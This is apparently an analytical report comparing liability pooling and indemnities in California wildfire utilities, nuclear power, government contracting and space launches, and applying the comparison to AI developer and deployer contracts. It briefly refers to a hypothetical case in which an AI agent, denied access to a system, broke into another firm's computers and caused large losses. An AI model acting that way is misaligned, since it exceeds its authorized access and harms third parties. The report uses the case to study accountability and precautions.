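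The Eaton fire of January 2025 killed 19 people and destroyed much of Altadena, near Los Angeles. Government investigators concluded in August 2026 that the fire began when an Edison transmission line, unused since 1971, briefly became energized in high winds and threw sparks into dry brush. Estimates of the cost run to tens of billions of dollars. At the end of 2025, Edison faced about 1,500 lawsuits from 20,000 individual plaintiffs, along with insurers and public agencies.

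This one fire could exhaust the fund, which held just over $14 billion in May 2026 and was still due more contributions. PG&E's shareholders and customers would then have paid for much of the damage from a fire on Edison's network. Edison has also sued Los Angeles County, the city of Pasadena and local water companies to recover money, arguing that their negligence made the damage worse.

In September 2025, before investigators had established the cause of the fire, the legislature passed Senate Bill 254, which could add $18 billion to the fund. Customers would contribute up to $9 billion by paying the charge until 2045, and shareholders the other $9 billion. The utilities agreed on how to divide the shareholders' part, with an adjustment for risk. Lawmakers had intended the fund to last ten years, while the utilities made their equipment safer. After this extension, a utility might reasonably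 expect the state to help again if another fire emptied the fund.

As of early November 2026, the commission had not decided whether Edison acted prudently. Edison's chief executive, Pedro Pizarro, says it did, in which case the fund would cover all claims above the first layer. The Los Angeles County district attorney is investigating whether to bring criminal charges. An investment firm's report alleges willful disregard, which Pizarro denies. The review normally begins only after the utility has settled nearly all claims, so shareholders may not learn what they owe until years after managers decided what to do about an old line.

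### Have the utilities become safer?

The commission thinks they have. Power lines and other electrical equipment started about 9 percent of California's wildfires from 2012 to 2021 and about 6 percent from 2022 to 2024. But the commission warns that weather strongly affects the yearly figures. The percentage would also fall if fires with other causes became more common. The later period covers only three years and ends just before the Eaton fire.

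The number of fires is also a poor measure of the damage. Between 2011 and 2020, power lines started about 9 percent of California's wildfires but 4 of the 11 most destructive.

The Wildfire Fund's effect is even harder to determine. The state had begun to require safety plans before 2019, then strengthened them and introduced safety certificates when it created the fund. The companies also began to cut power in dangerous winds, insulate lines, clear more trees and install cameras. These measures probably explain much of any real improvement, regardless of who pays for the fires. All three large companies joined the fund, so there is no similar company to compare them with. California's publicly owned utilities are outside the fund, but they mostly serve compact urban areas, where fires are less likely to spread from power lines.

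The utilities have spent more on prevention, and they collected $14.2 billion from customers for it between 2019 and 2024. By the end of 2024, prevention cost the average household more than liability did, although the liability figures below exclude the higher borrowing costs that wildfire risk causes.

| Company | Average monthly bill | Part for wildfire liability | Part for wildfire prevention |
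|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | $212 | $10 | $31 |
| Edison | $159 | $10 | $17 |
| SDG&E | $153 | $10 | $11 |

The commission argues that liability pushes utilities to prevent almost any ignition, even at extraordinary cost. But customers also pay for the prevention work, which can encourage overspending too. The high spending therefore doesn't show that the companies expect to bear the damages. The rules before 2025 added to the overspending problem by letting utilities do wildfire work first and request money beyond their budgets afterwards. The commission often could not judge whether a measure was good value until the work was done. Senate Bill 254 now requires it to review the expected costs in advance.

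Utilities also profit from some precautions more than others. A company earns a return on money it invests in burying power lines but not on money it spends trimming trees. The commission most recently set the return on equity at just under 10 percent, according to a working draft from the Senate committee. Burying a mile of line costs roughly $2.3 million to $5.6 million. PG&E had buried 1,000 miles by the end of 2025. By that August, Edison had reported burying only 48, but it had covered more than 6,000 miles with insulation, which is cheaper and faster. Both face the same liability rules, so liability alone can't explain the difference, though terrain might. Ava Community Energy's *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) suggests that PG&E's spending on tree work and burying lines may be poor value compared with strengthening overhead lines, making them switch off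 faster after a fault, or shutting off power in dangerous weather.

Lawmakers have tried to make large projects less attractive to utilities. The 2019 law barred shareholders from earning a return on the first $5 billion of wildfire investments, and the 2025 law extended the ban to another $6 billion. The companies can still recover the cost of these investments. Hausman and Muehlenbachs found a similar imbalance between repairs and new pipes at gas utilities.

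A utility can collect money for precautions and hold a safety certificate without doing all the work. According to state documents cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Facing protests, Newsom drops most of plan limiting utility wildfire liabilities* (2026), Edison did not carry out hundreds of millions of dollars of approved transmission maintenance in the four years before the Eaton fire. Regulators had also wanted utilities to remove abandoned lines but backed down when the companies objected, according to the newspaper's *California lawmakers kill wildfire bill after utility complaints* (2026). Neither fact shows that recovering damages from customers caused the neglect.

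Executive pay could give managers a reason to prevent fires even when shareholders recover the cost, but there is little sign that it has done so consistently. The state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety found that not every utility gave safety enough weight in its pay structure. Edison's parent company raised its top executives' pay in 2025, the year of the Eaton fire. Its profit rose that year from $1.3 billion to $4.5 billion, an increase the Los Angeles Times attributes partly to the 2019 protections.

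Investors seem to doubt that the utilities will recover everything. PG&E has requested an 11.3 percent return on equity, which it says investors need partly because of strict liability. Share prices also fell sharply in August 2026 when lawmakers left a plan to reduce the utilities' liability out of a bill. The utilities therefore still have some financial reason to prevent fires, although share prices don't show whether managers act on it.

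### Utilities, customers and survivors

The utilities argue that protecting shareholders also benefits customers, who pay the higher borrowing costs that weaker credit ratings bring. In 2019, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that downgrading the companies from A to BB would cost customers another $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion a year. The companies also say they can't reduce their exposure by leaving dangerous areas, because the law requires them to serve everyone in their territories. Caroline Choi, an Edison executive, denies that a permanent liability limit would change the company's focus on preventing fires.

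A cap on shareholders' liability does make borrowing cheaper, but it also moves the cost of the worst fires from shareholders to customers. Customers might still save money overall if interest costs fell enough, but that depends on how often imprudent utilities cause fires with damages above the cap.

Mark Toney of the Utility Reform Network, a ratepayer advocacy group, says customers' liability should be capped instead of shareholders'. Jamie Court of Consumer Watchdog argues that utilities have no reason to take safety seriously if customers pay most of the cost of their fires. That overstates the problem, since a utility could still have to repay billions of dollars. His argument is strongest for losses above the shareholders' cap, because preventing further damage then saves shareholders nothing unless they risk a finding of willful disregard.

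Survivors want both accountability and quick payment, and these goals can conflict. A coalition of wildfire victims supported the 2019 law and its fund. In 2026, Eaton Fire survivors protested a proposal that would have reduced some victims' payments, chanting that shareholders should pay. Court and Joy Chen, who leads Every Fire Survivor's Network, argued that if investors don't trust the utilities to stop causing fires, the utilities should solve that problem by no longer causing them.

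The commission also objects that when the utility pays for everything, as it does under the current system, other people have less reason to reduce the damage by clearing forests or making homes harder to burn. The commission would have more parties contribute, such as local governments and insurers, while still making the utility bear an initial loss and repay more for worse conduct.

### The 2026 study and the bills that failed

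Senate Bill 254 also ordered a study of how to share these costs. The California Earthquake Authority, which runs the fund, published the study in April 2026. Its many options included ending strict liability for utility fires and ending subrogation, the right of insurers to reclaim from utilities what they have paid homeowners. Mondaq's *Looking Ahead At California's Shifting Wildfire Liability Landscape* (2026) reports the study's estimate that ending subrogation alone would cut utilities' settlement payments by 35 to 40 percent.

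Other options would keep strict liability but change who pays. The state could sell liability insurance to utilities, or cover losses that exceed a pool the utilities fund themselves. It could also find new contributors to the Wildfire Fund, or pass some of the fund's risk to outside investors or insurers. The study also suggested setting a minimum weight for safety in executive pay and creating a confidential system for reporting hazards. These measures would preserve some incentive to take care even if shareholders paid less after a fire.

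Governor Gavin Newsom proposed reducing what utilities owe to insurers, local governments and some survivors. Insurers warned that home insurance premiums could rise by up to 50 percent. After weeks of negotiation and protests, Newsom accepted a much narrower bill, Senate Bill 492. Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers strike wildfire deal* (2026) describes a voluntary program that would have paid survivors faster and a ban on bonuses for utility chief executives in years when their companies caused fatal fires.

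The utilities objected that the bill left their largest financial risks in place. KTVU's *Wildfire victim compromise bill collapses in California Assembly* reports that their chief executives warned it could lead to bankruptcy. On September 1, the Assembly declined to vote on the bill, and it died. Edison's shares rose by nearly 9 percent that day and PG&E's by 6 percent, reversing much of their recent decline.

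Newsom did sign several narrower measures. According to California Political Review's *Newsom's signing saga is over* (2026), one requires the commission to consider lower profit rates for some investments, such as buried power lines. Another requires it to fine utilities that improperly charge costs to customers.

By November, the utilities were lobbying to make their liability limit permanent. Under current law, it ends when the fund and its $18 billion extension run out. Newsom said he was willing to call a special session, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). But all unfinished bills had lapsed by December, leaving the limit and the fund unchanged. A legislative expert quoted in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) expected the next legislature and governor to take up the issue in January 2027.

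### What carries over to AI companies

Unlike utilities, AI developers don't have guaranteed customers. California is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, but no commission could add any damages to every OpenAI customer's bill, and those customers can move to a rival. A developer could recover losses as a utility does only if a law imposed a charge on every developer's customers, or if competition were very weak.

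An AI developer can also reduce its risk by delaying a model, limiting who uses it or withdrawing it, whereas a utility must keep supplying electricity to remote towns whether or not it is profitable. Generous recovery of liability costs could therefore have a larger effect on how much risky activity developers undertake than on how much utilities do.

A conduct test would be harder to apply to AI. California's regulators have detailed standards for power lines, including tree clearance and pole strength. They review each utility's plans and costs, and fire investigators can often identify the line that started a fire. Even so, regulators let an abandoned line stay in place and may need years to judge its owner's conduct. An AI regulator would have fewer established standards to apply and might struggle to trace an accident through several companies' agents.

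Presuming that certified companies acted reasonably would create a similar risk in either industry. If a developer could get a certificate by writing plans and setting up committees, it might do so without finding the flaw that later caused harm. A pool of a few AI companies could also resemble the Wildfire Fund, with one company's disaster using up money that its rivals had contributed. California's liability limit would be harder to copy because it depends on the regulated value of a utility's network, and AI companies have no equivalent figure. A limit based on physical equipment could be very low for a developer that rents its computers, even if its models were as dangerous as those of other developers.

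## Nuclear pools and government indemnities

American nuclear operators have shared their liability since the 1970s, much longer than California's utilities have. The law behind this system, the Price-Anderson Act, dates from 1957, when power companies were wary of running reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them. Insurers had never offered any American industry more than $15 million of liability cover, but they pooled their resources to offer $60 million. The federal government promised another $500 million, and the act capped total liability at $560 million.

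### Who pays after a reactor accident

Reactor owners must now carry $500 million of private liability insurance for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident does more than $500 million of damage to outsiders, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the liability limit for one accident at about $16.3 billion.

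| Source of the money | Who provides it | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Shared charge | Owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million each | About $15 billion |
| 5 percent surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Further relief | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No set amount |

Owners pay the shared charge only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.7 billion in total.

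If damages exceed the ceiling, Congress has committed to consider further relief. The law doesn't specify where the money would come from, so victims have no guarantee of full payment. The original federal indemnity ended for large reactors in 1982, when the 80th reactor received its license and private money could cover the whole of the old $560 million ceiling. Reactors under 100 megawatts still have that ceiling, and the government pays the part their insurance doesn't cover.

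The operator's insurance pays even if a supplier caused the accident, because the site's policy covers anyone who may have contributed except the federal government (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, report for the NRC, 2021). After a severe release of radiation, the operator and its insurers give up most of their legal defenses, so victims need to prove only that the release harmed them, which amounts to strict liability.

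Insurers like this arrangement because they can supply only a limited amount of nuclear cover. If every maker of pumps and valves needed its own policy, less cover would be left for operators, and one accident could trigger many policies at once. But channeling liability to the operator also leaves suppliers with no third-party liability costs, as if they had recovered all of them. The maker of a faulty valve may lose customers, but it pays no damages to the reactor's neighbors. The operator has to keep its suppliers careful by choosing them well and inspecting their work.

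### The insurers and the inspectors

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which had 23 member insurers in 2019, is the only pool that sells liability cover for reactor sites. Its premiums depend mostly on a reactor's size and location, which the operator can't easily change after building the plant. ANI also considers the reactor's type, containment building and operating history, and it gives credits or adds charges for past performance. The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, so even a generous credit would save an operator little.

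Operators can get back much of what they pay in premiums, but the refund depends on the whole industry's claims, not on their own safety. ANI puts about 75 percent of each premium into a reserve, holds it for ten years, and then returns part of it. In 2018 it refunded $53 million, or 92 percent of the reserve premiums that operators had paid in 2008. An operator that prevents a claim therefore shares the benefit with all the others.

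ANI can put pressure on an operator in other ways. The $500 million limit applies to the policy's whole lifetime, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*. Claims reduce it, and ANI can choose whether to restore it, although it usually has. ANI also sends specialized engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with operators. Its members kept 66 percent of the risk in 2019, up from 31 percent in 1998, so they have more of their own money at stake.

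Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual of nuclear utilities that mainly insures their own plants. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this onsite insurance so that an operator can afford to stabilize and clean up a damaged reactor. Because members share losses, each has a reason to want the others to maintain their plants. NEIL is also exposed to third-party claims, since it reinsured about 27 percent of American Nuclear Insurers' liability risk in 2019.

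Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that NEIL's members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects its members' plants and spreads good practices among them, but it pays no claims. In one case Trout describes, a utility's managers ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO took its concerns to the utility's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The threat of losing their job may influence a manager more than a small change in the company's premium.

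### Did pooling make reactors safer?

Trout calls the nuclear system a successful precedent and recommends a similar one for AI. He argues that an insurer without competitors can pay for safety research and give useful advice without worrying that a rival will copy it. Operators also can't drop a demanding insurer if the law requires them to have cover. Reddy, in an essay on insurance for AI, adds that the shared charge gave every operator a stake in the others' safety. Neither compares accident rates with and without pooling.

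Reactors seem to have become safer. The NRC counts precursors, events that could have damaged a reactor core if more had gone wrong. Arceneaux and colleagues report that precursors generally became less common over the ten years to 2020, although the trend was flat in two categories. The NRC credits its own oversight. No commercial American reactor has melted down since 1979, when one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, with no detectable effect on anyone's health.

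But meltdowns are so rare that a long gap without one is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Arceneaux and colleagues put the probability of core damage at 5 percent over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. At that rate, the chance of going 45 years without core damage is about 79 percent. If the risk were three times as high, the chance would still be 48 percent.

The insurers had no reliable estimate of the risk either. Without a record of disasters, the original underwriters relied on judgment, and their successors still do. The insurers eventually returned 63 percent of the reserve premiums they had collected from 1957 to 1975, so their early premiums had more than covered the claims. This doesn't show that they had judged the chance of a catastrophe correctly, because there had been no catastrophe to test their estimates against.

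Premiums also changed little after the accidents that might have taught insurers the most. After Three Mile Island, insurers increased the available cover from $140 million to $160 million, and premiums rose only modestly. In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the cores of three reactors melted. One company left ANI, but the pool's premiums stayed the same. The NRC, however, required operators to prepare for larger floods and earthquakes and to have new equipment for handling a damaged core. Operators therefore had to make safety changes after Fukushima because of regulation rather than higher premiums.

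Fear of losing their plants explains INPO's creation better than the shared charge does. Congress had already approved the charge in 1975, but operators founded INPO only after Three Mile Island. The charge was also small, about $5 million per reactor judging by the figures for 1982. According to Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), operators had realized that an accident at any one plant could close them all. A closure would cost an operator far more than $5 million.

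Today's larger charge gives operators more reason to watch one another, but it does little to make an operator prevent its own accident. In a $16.3 billion accident, a company whose only reactor caused the damage would pay about $166 million, or 1 percent of the total. The owner of a reactor that wasn't involved would pay the same. In the five-firm pool modeled earlier, a member had little reason to test unless it faced a retention or a penalty, and the shared charge includes neither. The advance fee for this layer, which was $30,000 per reactor in 2019, doesn't vary with risk either.

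### What an operator loses with its reactor

Operators have a much larger incentive to protect their own property than to avoid liability. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, while insurers paid $71 million for liability claims and legal costs. Operators also lose the income from a ruined reactor. These losses encourage them to prevent meltdowns, but not necessarily to protect the neighbors if one occurs.

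*Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* (Lochbaum 2014) gives an example of each kind of precaution. In about 1990, the owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania spent $100 million on an extra emergency generator that the NRC didn't require. The NRC lets a reactor run for only a few days with a broken generator, so a spare could pay for itself by avoiding shutdowns. After Fukushima, American owners didn't install filters that would trap radioactive material when operators vent gas from a damaged reactor, although NRC staff had recommended them for some plants at a cost of about $15 million per reactor. A filter can't save the reactor because it helps only after the core is badly damaged.

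Lochbaum blames the Price-Anderson Act because an owner that installs a filter gets no reduction in its liability premium. He may overstate the point, since ANI does consider a reactor's containment. But at today's average premium for a single reactor, an owner would need more than 13 years to save the cost of a filter even if it paid no premium at all. A company generally has good reason to take precautions that protect both itself and outsiders, even without liability. Liability is most needed for precautions that protect only outsiders, and the nuclear system gives operators very little incentive to take those.

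Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned most American reactors and could often charge customers for the more expensive replacement power when a reactor shut down. Utilities then sold or transferred about half of the reactors to companies whose prices were not regulated, which lost income whenever a reactor stopped. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation and found that safety improved after the transfers.

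An earlier version in her thesis gives the size of the changes:

| Measure of safety | Estimated change after transfer |
|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% |
| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | −35% |
| Workers' total radiation exposure | −25% |
| Average exposure per worker | −18% |

The estimates are imprecise, but they rule out even moderate increases in the number of unsafe events. The reactors also ran more after the transfers, which gave them more opportunities for accidents. The reductions per unit of electricity were larger and clearer. Hausman's summary of the research, *Despite previous worries* (2014), concludes more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved.

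Both groups of reactors had the same liability system and the same federal safety regulator, so neither liability nor regulation is likely to explain the difference. The result suggests that a company takes more care when it can no longer pass the cost of outages to customers, even if its liability to outsiders doesn't change. But a few companies bought many of the reactors and may have managed them better, and some sellers may have made repairs to attract a buyer. Hausman also can't observe the risk of a catastrophe directly.

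Every reactor was in the pool throughout, so the study can't measure what the pool contributed or show that it failed. INPO's inspections may well have helped, and Trout cites commentators who consider INPO very effective. But he attributes its success to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the threat of regulation as well as to shared financial risk. Nobody can separate these influences from the accident record alone, because they all grew stronger after the same accident in 1979.

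### What the liability ceiling is worth

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability ceiling an unjustified subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents. Estimates of the subsidy's value vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year in a 1990 article. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated only about $600,000 in its 2008 report *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*.

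The size of the subsidy depends heavily on how often core damage would lead to a disaster. Suppose the chance of core damage somewhere in the country is 0.5 percent a year, and one such accident in ten does $200 billion of harm. The harm above the ceiling then averages about $92 million a year, or roughly $1 million per reactor. The annual subsidy per reactor would be about $100,000 if one accident in a hundred were that bad, and nearly $10 million if all of them were.

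The cost of the Fukushima disaster is uncertain too. Arceneaux and colleagues put it above $200 billion, counting replacement electricity and damage to reputations. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, because the shared charge would apply once for each reactor. Congress would have to decide whether anyone paid for damage above that amount.

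A subsidy of $1 million a year wouldn't persuade many companies to build a reactor. The liability ceiling has a larger effect on precautions against the worst accidents, because an operator owes the same amount whether an accident does $20 billion or $200 billion of damage. Trout replies that companies can't pay more than they own anyway, so a ceiling well above a company's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, gives the company more reason to be careful than unlimited liability would. That is true if the premium reflects the company's risk up to the ceiling. For American reactors, ANI adjusts premiums for risk only on the first $500 million, about 3 percent of the amount up to the ceiling.

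### Indemnities for government contractors

Private contractors run nuclear weapons plants and laboratories for the Department of Energy. The Price-Anderson Act lets the department indemnify them for their entire liability, which is capped at $16.6 billion per accident in the United States. Taxpayers pay for the damage, rather than other contractors. The department can still fine a contractor for breaking safety rules, although a nonprofit contractor's fines can't exceed its management fees under the contract. A contractor's employees and directors can also face criminal penalties for knowing and willful violations.

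The Department of Energy (2023) maintains that the indemnity supports nuclear safety. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021) argues that most contractors couldn't risk doing the work without it. This suggests that the indemnity increases the amount of dangerous work private companies accept, which may be what the government wants. The argument isn't evidence of how carefully they do the work.

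The government makes a broader promise in clause 52.228-7 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a standard clause for contracts that reimburse a contractor's costs. The government repays the contractor for injuries and property damage to third parties that insurance doesn't cover, even if the contractor was negligent. It also pays the reasonable cost of any insurance it requires the contractor to carry. Repayment depends on whether the agency has money available when the claim arises.

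The clause excludes liability caused by the willful misconduct or bad faith of senior managers, such as those who run the whole business or all of its operations at one site. The government still pays if an engineer carelessly skips a test, but it can refuse if the head of the plant deliberately orders the engineer to skip it. A contractor therefore has a strong reason to prevent deliberate misconduct by senior managers, but the clause gives it little reason to train or supervise everyone else.

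For unusually hazardous or nuclear work, an agency can also grant an indemnity under Public Law 85-804, a 1958 national defense law. A contractor that handles missile propellant, for example, may face claims far above the limits of any policy it can buy. A senior official must approve the indemnity, which covers losses above the contractor's insurance. Unlike repayment under the FAR clause, the indemnity doesn't depend on money Congress has already appropriated. Both exclude losses caused by willful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's principal officials.

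The government also reimburses the contractor's approved safety costs, so the contractor has little financial reason to take more care or less. But it can lose its fee, reputation or next contract, and government inspectors may be working at its site. These pressures could outweigh the indemnity's effect on its incentives, particularly if the company depends on government work.

An indemnified contractor committed environmental crimes at Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant near Denver. Rockwell, which ran the plant for the Department of Energy, pleaded guilty to them in 1992. A jury later awarded neighbors nearly $1 billion. However, Rockwell might have broken the law without an indemnity, and a single case can't show whether indemnified contractors do so more often.

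No study appears to have measured whether indemnities make contractors less careful. Counting accidents wouldn't answer the question, because agencies give the strongest protection for the most dangerous work. Indemnified contractors would probably have worse accidents even if they were more careful than others. A better study would compare similar projects before and after an agency granted or refused an indemnity. The closest evidence comes from the gas utilities that could charge customers for both leaks and repairs and neglected cheap repairs until safety rules tightened.

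### Insurance for commercial space launches

American law divides liability for commercial rocket launches differently. Before a launch, the Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest third-party loss that could realistically happen. The launch company must insure itself against third-party claims up to that amount or $500 million, whichever is less. If claims exceed the insurance, the government may pay the next $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989. Congress must first approve the money, and the government doesn't cover claims resulting from the company's willful misconduct. The company is liable for anything above the government's share.

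A safer launch can need less insurance because the FAA bases the required amount on the particular rocket and flight path. A company that launches over empty ocean may save money compared with one that flies near a city. Nuclear operators can't reduce their required coverage this way, since every large site must carry the same $500 million whatever its design or safety record.

A small launch company would be judgment-proof against a loss that exceeded the government's share, so its liability for the excess is a weaker incentive than it seems. Congress has repeatedly renewed the government's promise, and no accident in its first three decades caused enough damage to use it. Here too, nobody seems to have measured how the promise affects care. Comparing failure rates alone would reveal little about how carefully a company protects people on the ground, because rockets fail for many reasons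 unrelated to who pays, and a failed launch usually destroys the company's own rocket and its customer's satellite.

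## Indemnities and caps in AI contracts

Under American nuclear law, a company that makes reactor parts owes nothing to neighbors harmed by an accident, because the reactor's operator pays for all the damage. AI developers similarly try to pass liability to the companies that deploy their models, but they do it by contract. This protects them less, because someone who never signed the contract can still sue the developer.

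### Copyright claims and everything else

Developers promise to pay for one kind of third-party claim. If someone sues a business customer claiming that a model's output infringes a copyright or other intellectual property right, the developer usually defends the customer and pays any damages. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Adobe, IBM and Shutterstock among the companies that offered this protection by late 2023, when Anthropic joined them. Users of free versions generally don't get it.

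The details for two of the largest developers come from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, and from OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and the services agreement it published in May 2025. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, OpenAI's January 2026 business terms keep the same cap and a similar intellectual property indemnity.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
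| Developer pays for | Intellectual property claims over paid use, output or training data | Intellectual property claims over the service or its output |
| Main exclusions | Customer modified the output, combined it with other technology, or should have known it infringed | The same, and also cases where the customer disabled or ignored safety features |
| Customer pays for | Claims related to its data or to breaches of the usage rules | Claims related to its applications, its content or breaches of the agreement |
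| Cap on other liability between them | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments |
| What the cap doesn't limit | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, willful misconduct and the customer's bills |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to pay when a customer's AI system injures someone, damages a computer network or does something nobody authorized, but the customer's promise can cover all of these. OpenAI's customers must pay for any third-party claim related to their applications, with no exception for harm that OpenAI could have prevented. Anthropic asks for less, because its customers don't have to pay to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, willful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract.

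Google's terms follow the same pattern. In *Shared fate*, Google Cloud executives Suggs and Venables (2023) promised that the company would cover copyright claims over both its training data and its models' output. In return, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, customers must defend Google against claims arising from their data, their applications or their breaches of Google's acceptable use policy. In October 2026 Google extended the duty for policy breaches to those involving AI agents.

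Smaller vendors may offer customers less protection. State of AI, a website that collects figures on the industry, cites a March 2025 survey by TermScout and Stanford's CodeX center, which found that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability but only 33 percent offered an intellectual property indemnity. In addition, 17 percent of the contracts included a warranty that the product would comply with its documentation. The website doesn't give the sample size, so it is hard to know how well these figures represent the market. The site is also not always reliable. Another of its pages claims that Anthropic and Google publish no standing indemnity, which the two companies' own pages contradict.

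### A cap binds only the companies that signed

Suppose the developer in the port case used OpenAI's standard terms, and the freight company paid it $500,000 in the year before the agent caused $40 million of damage. If the cold-storage business sues the freight company and wins, the freight company can recover at most $500,000 from the developer under the contract, unless it proves gross negligence or willful misconduct. It may recover nothing, because the agreement also excludes indirect and consequential damages.

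If the cold-storage business sues the developer instead and wins, the developer owes the full $40 million despite the cap. The developer can then demand the money from the freight company under the indemnity, because the claim relates to the freight company's application. The cap doesn't limit the indemnity either, so the freight company could owe 80 times what it paid for the model, unless a law voids the clause.

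xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* illustrates the limits of such clauses. Customers agree that xAI isn't liable for damages that they or any third party suffer because of a model's output. The customer can give up its own claims this way, but it can't give up a stranger's.

Even with the indemnity, if the freight company has $2 million in assets and no insurance, the developer bears at least $38 million of the loss. When harm comes from the developer's own testing, as in the Hugging Face attack, the developer has no deployer to pass the cost to.

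Customers get the least protection for the newest products. OpenAI disclaims all liability to customers for beta services, and Google Cloud's output indemnity on its main developer platform covers only generally available models. Early customers therefore bear more of the cost when the least is known about a product's risks.

Both developers also hold customers responsible for what happens on their accounts. In September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, OpenAI added terms for "dots," its autonomous agents, that make users responsible for supervising the agents and for actions the agents take on their behalf, including purchases. The terms make it easier to blame the user, but they aren't in themselves a promise to repay OpenAI. A freight company could also deny responsibility by arguing that an agent that broke into another firm's computers wasn't acting on the freight company's behalf. Anthropic's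 broader wording makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

### When both parties can reduce the risk

Suppose an AI agent has a 4 percent chance each year of causing outsiders a $100 million loss, so the expected harm is $4 million. The developer can halve the probability for $0.8 million, and the deployer can halve it for $0.5 million. Both should act, because the probability then falls to 1 percent and the total cost is at its lowest, $2.3 million ($1.3 million in precautions plus $1 million in expected harm). If both companies can afford the whole loss, their contract determines whether they take these precautions.

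| Who pays for the loss under the contract | Does the developer act? | Does the deployer act? | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | No | Yes | $2.5m |
| Developer | Yes | No | $2.8m |
| Each pays half | No | Yes | $2.5m |
| Deployer, unless the developer was careless | Yes | Yes | $2.3m |
| Developer, unless the deployer was careless | Yes | Yes | $2.3m |

A full indemnity removes the protected company's reason to take precautions. Splitting the liability evenly doesn't solve the problem. The deployer's precaution costs $0.5 million and saves the deployer at least that much whatever the developer does, so the deployer takes it. The developer's precaution costs $0.8 million and would then prevent another $1 million of expected harm, but the developer would save only half of that, so it doesn't act.

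No other fixed split works here, because both parties will act only if the developer bears at least 80 percent of the loss and the deployer at least 50 percent, which adds up to 130 percent. The five developers in the liability pool had the same problem, since each paid for its own testing but shared the savings with the others. A fixed split can work if precautions are cheaper. For example, if the developer's precautions cost only $0.4 million, an even split would lead both parties to act.

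An indemnity that a careless company forfeits avoids this problem. Suppose the deployer pays unless the developer skipped its precaution. Skipping it would save the developer $0.8 million but expose it to an expected loss of $2 million, so the developer takes the precaution. The deployer then bears the whole remaining loss, so it takes care too. Both companies also take care if the developer gives the indemnity and the deployer can forfeit it. Who gives the indemnity affects how much each company pays, but they can offset that in the price of the license.

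If careful companies always keep their indemnity, the precaution is worthwhile for a developer only if careless developers lose theirs more than 40 percent of the time. For the deployer, whose precaution costs less, the threshold is 25 percent.

### What the developer and the deployer control

The developer decides how to train a model, which safeguards to add and how closely to monitor its use. In the port case, the developer could have trained the model to stop when a system denied it access, or blocked requests that looked like hacking. It could also have suspended the freight company's account, as Anthropic's terms allow when Anthropic reasonably believes a customer is breaking the usage rules.

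The deployer controls what the agent can do, what information it has and who supervises it. The freight company could have given the agent an account limited to booking slots, told it what to do when none were free, and required an employee to approve anything unusual.

It would probably be easier to prove that the deployer was careless than that the developer was. An investigator can check an agent's permissions and whether anyone approved its actions. To show that the developer trained the model carelessly, the deployer would need records it doesn't have and some agreement about what careful training involves. An indemnity from the developer that a careless deployer forfeits therefore looks easier to enforce than one from the deployer that a careless developer forfeits.

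Developers already use this arrangement for copyright. OpenAI withdraws its protection from customers that disable its filters or safety features. Google's two indemnities, which Suggs and Venables announced, fit the theory even better. Only Google chooses its training data, and it promised to cover claims about any of that data. Customers influence the output through their prompts, and Google promised to cover claims about output only if customers don't try to infringe and use tools such as source citations. Google may have had other reasons for setting different terms, such as what customers had asked for.

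For injury and cyber damage, customers indemnify the developer instead. OpenAI's customers indemnify it for claims about their applications, which resembles the first row of the table, where the deployer pays and the developer has no reason to act. Anthropic's exclusions bring its terms closer to the fourth row, but they don't mention negligence, and the parties could dispute whether negligence counts as a violation of law.

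The effect also depends on how much the deployer owns. If it can pay only $20 million of the $100 million loss, the developer still bears $80 million and has reason to reduce the risk. A broad indemnity therefore weakens the developer's care most when it comes from a rich deployer. But a deployer with less than $25 million to lose skips its own precaution even when it is certain to forfeit an indemnity. The developer would then have to reduce the risk itself, perhaps by restricting what that deployer's agents can do.

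### Open-weight models

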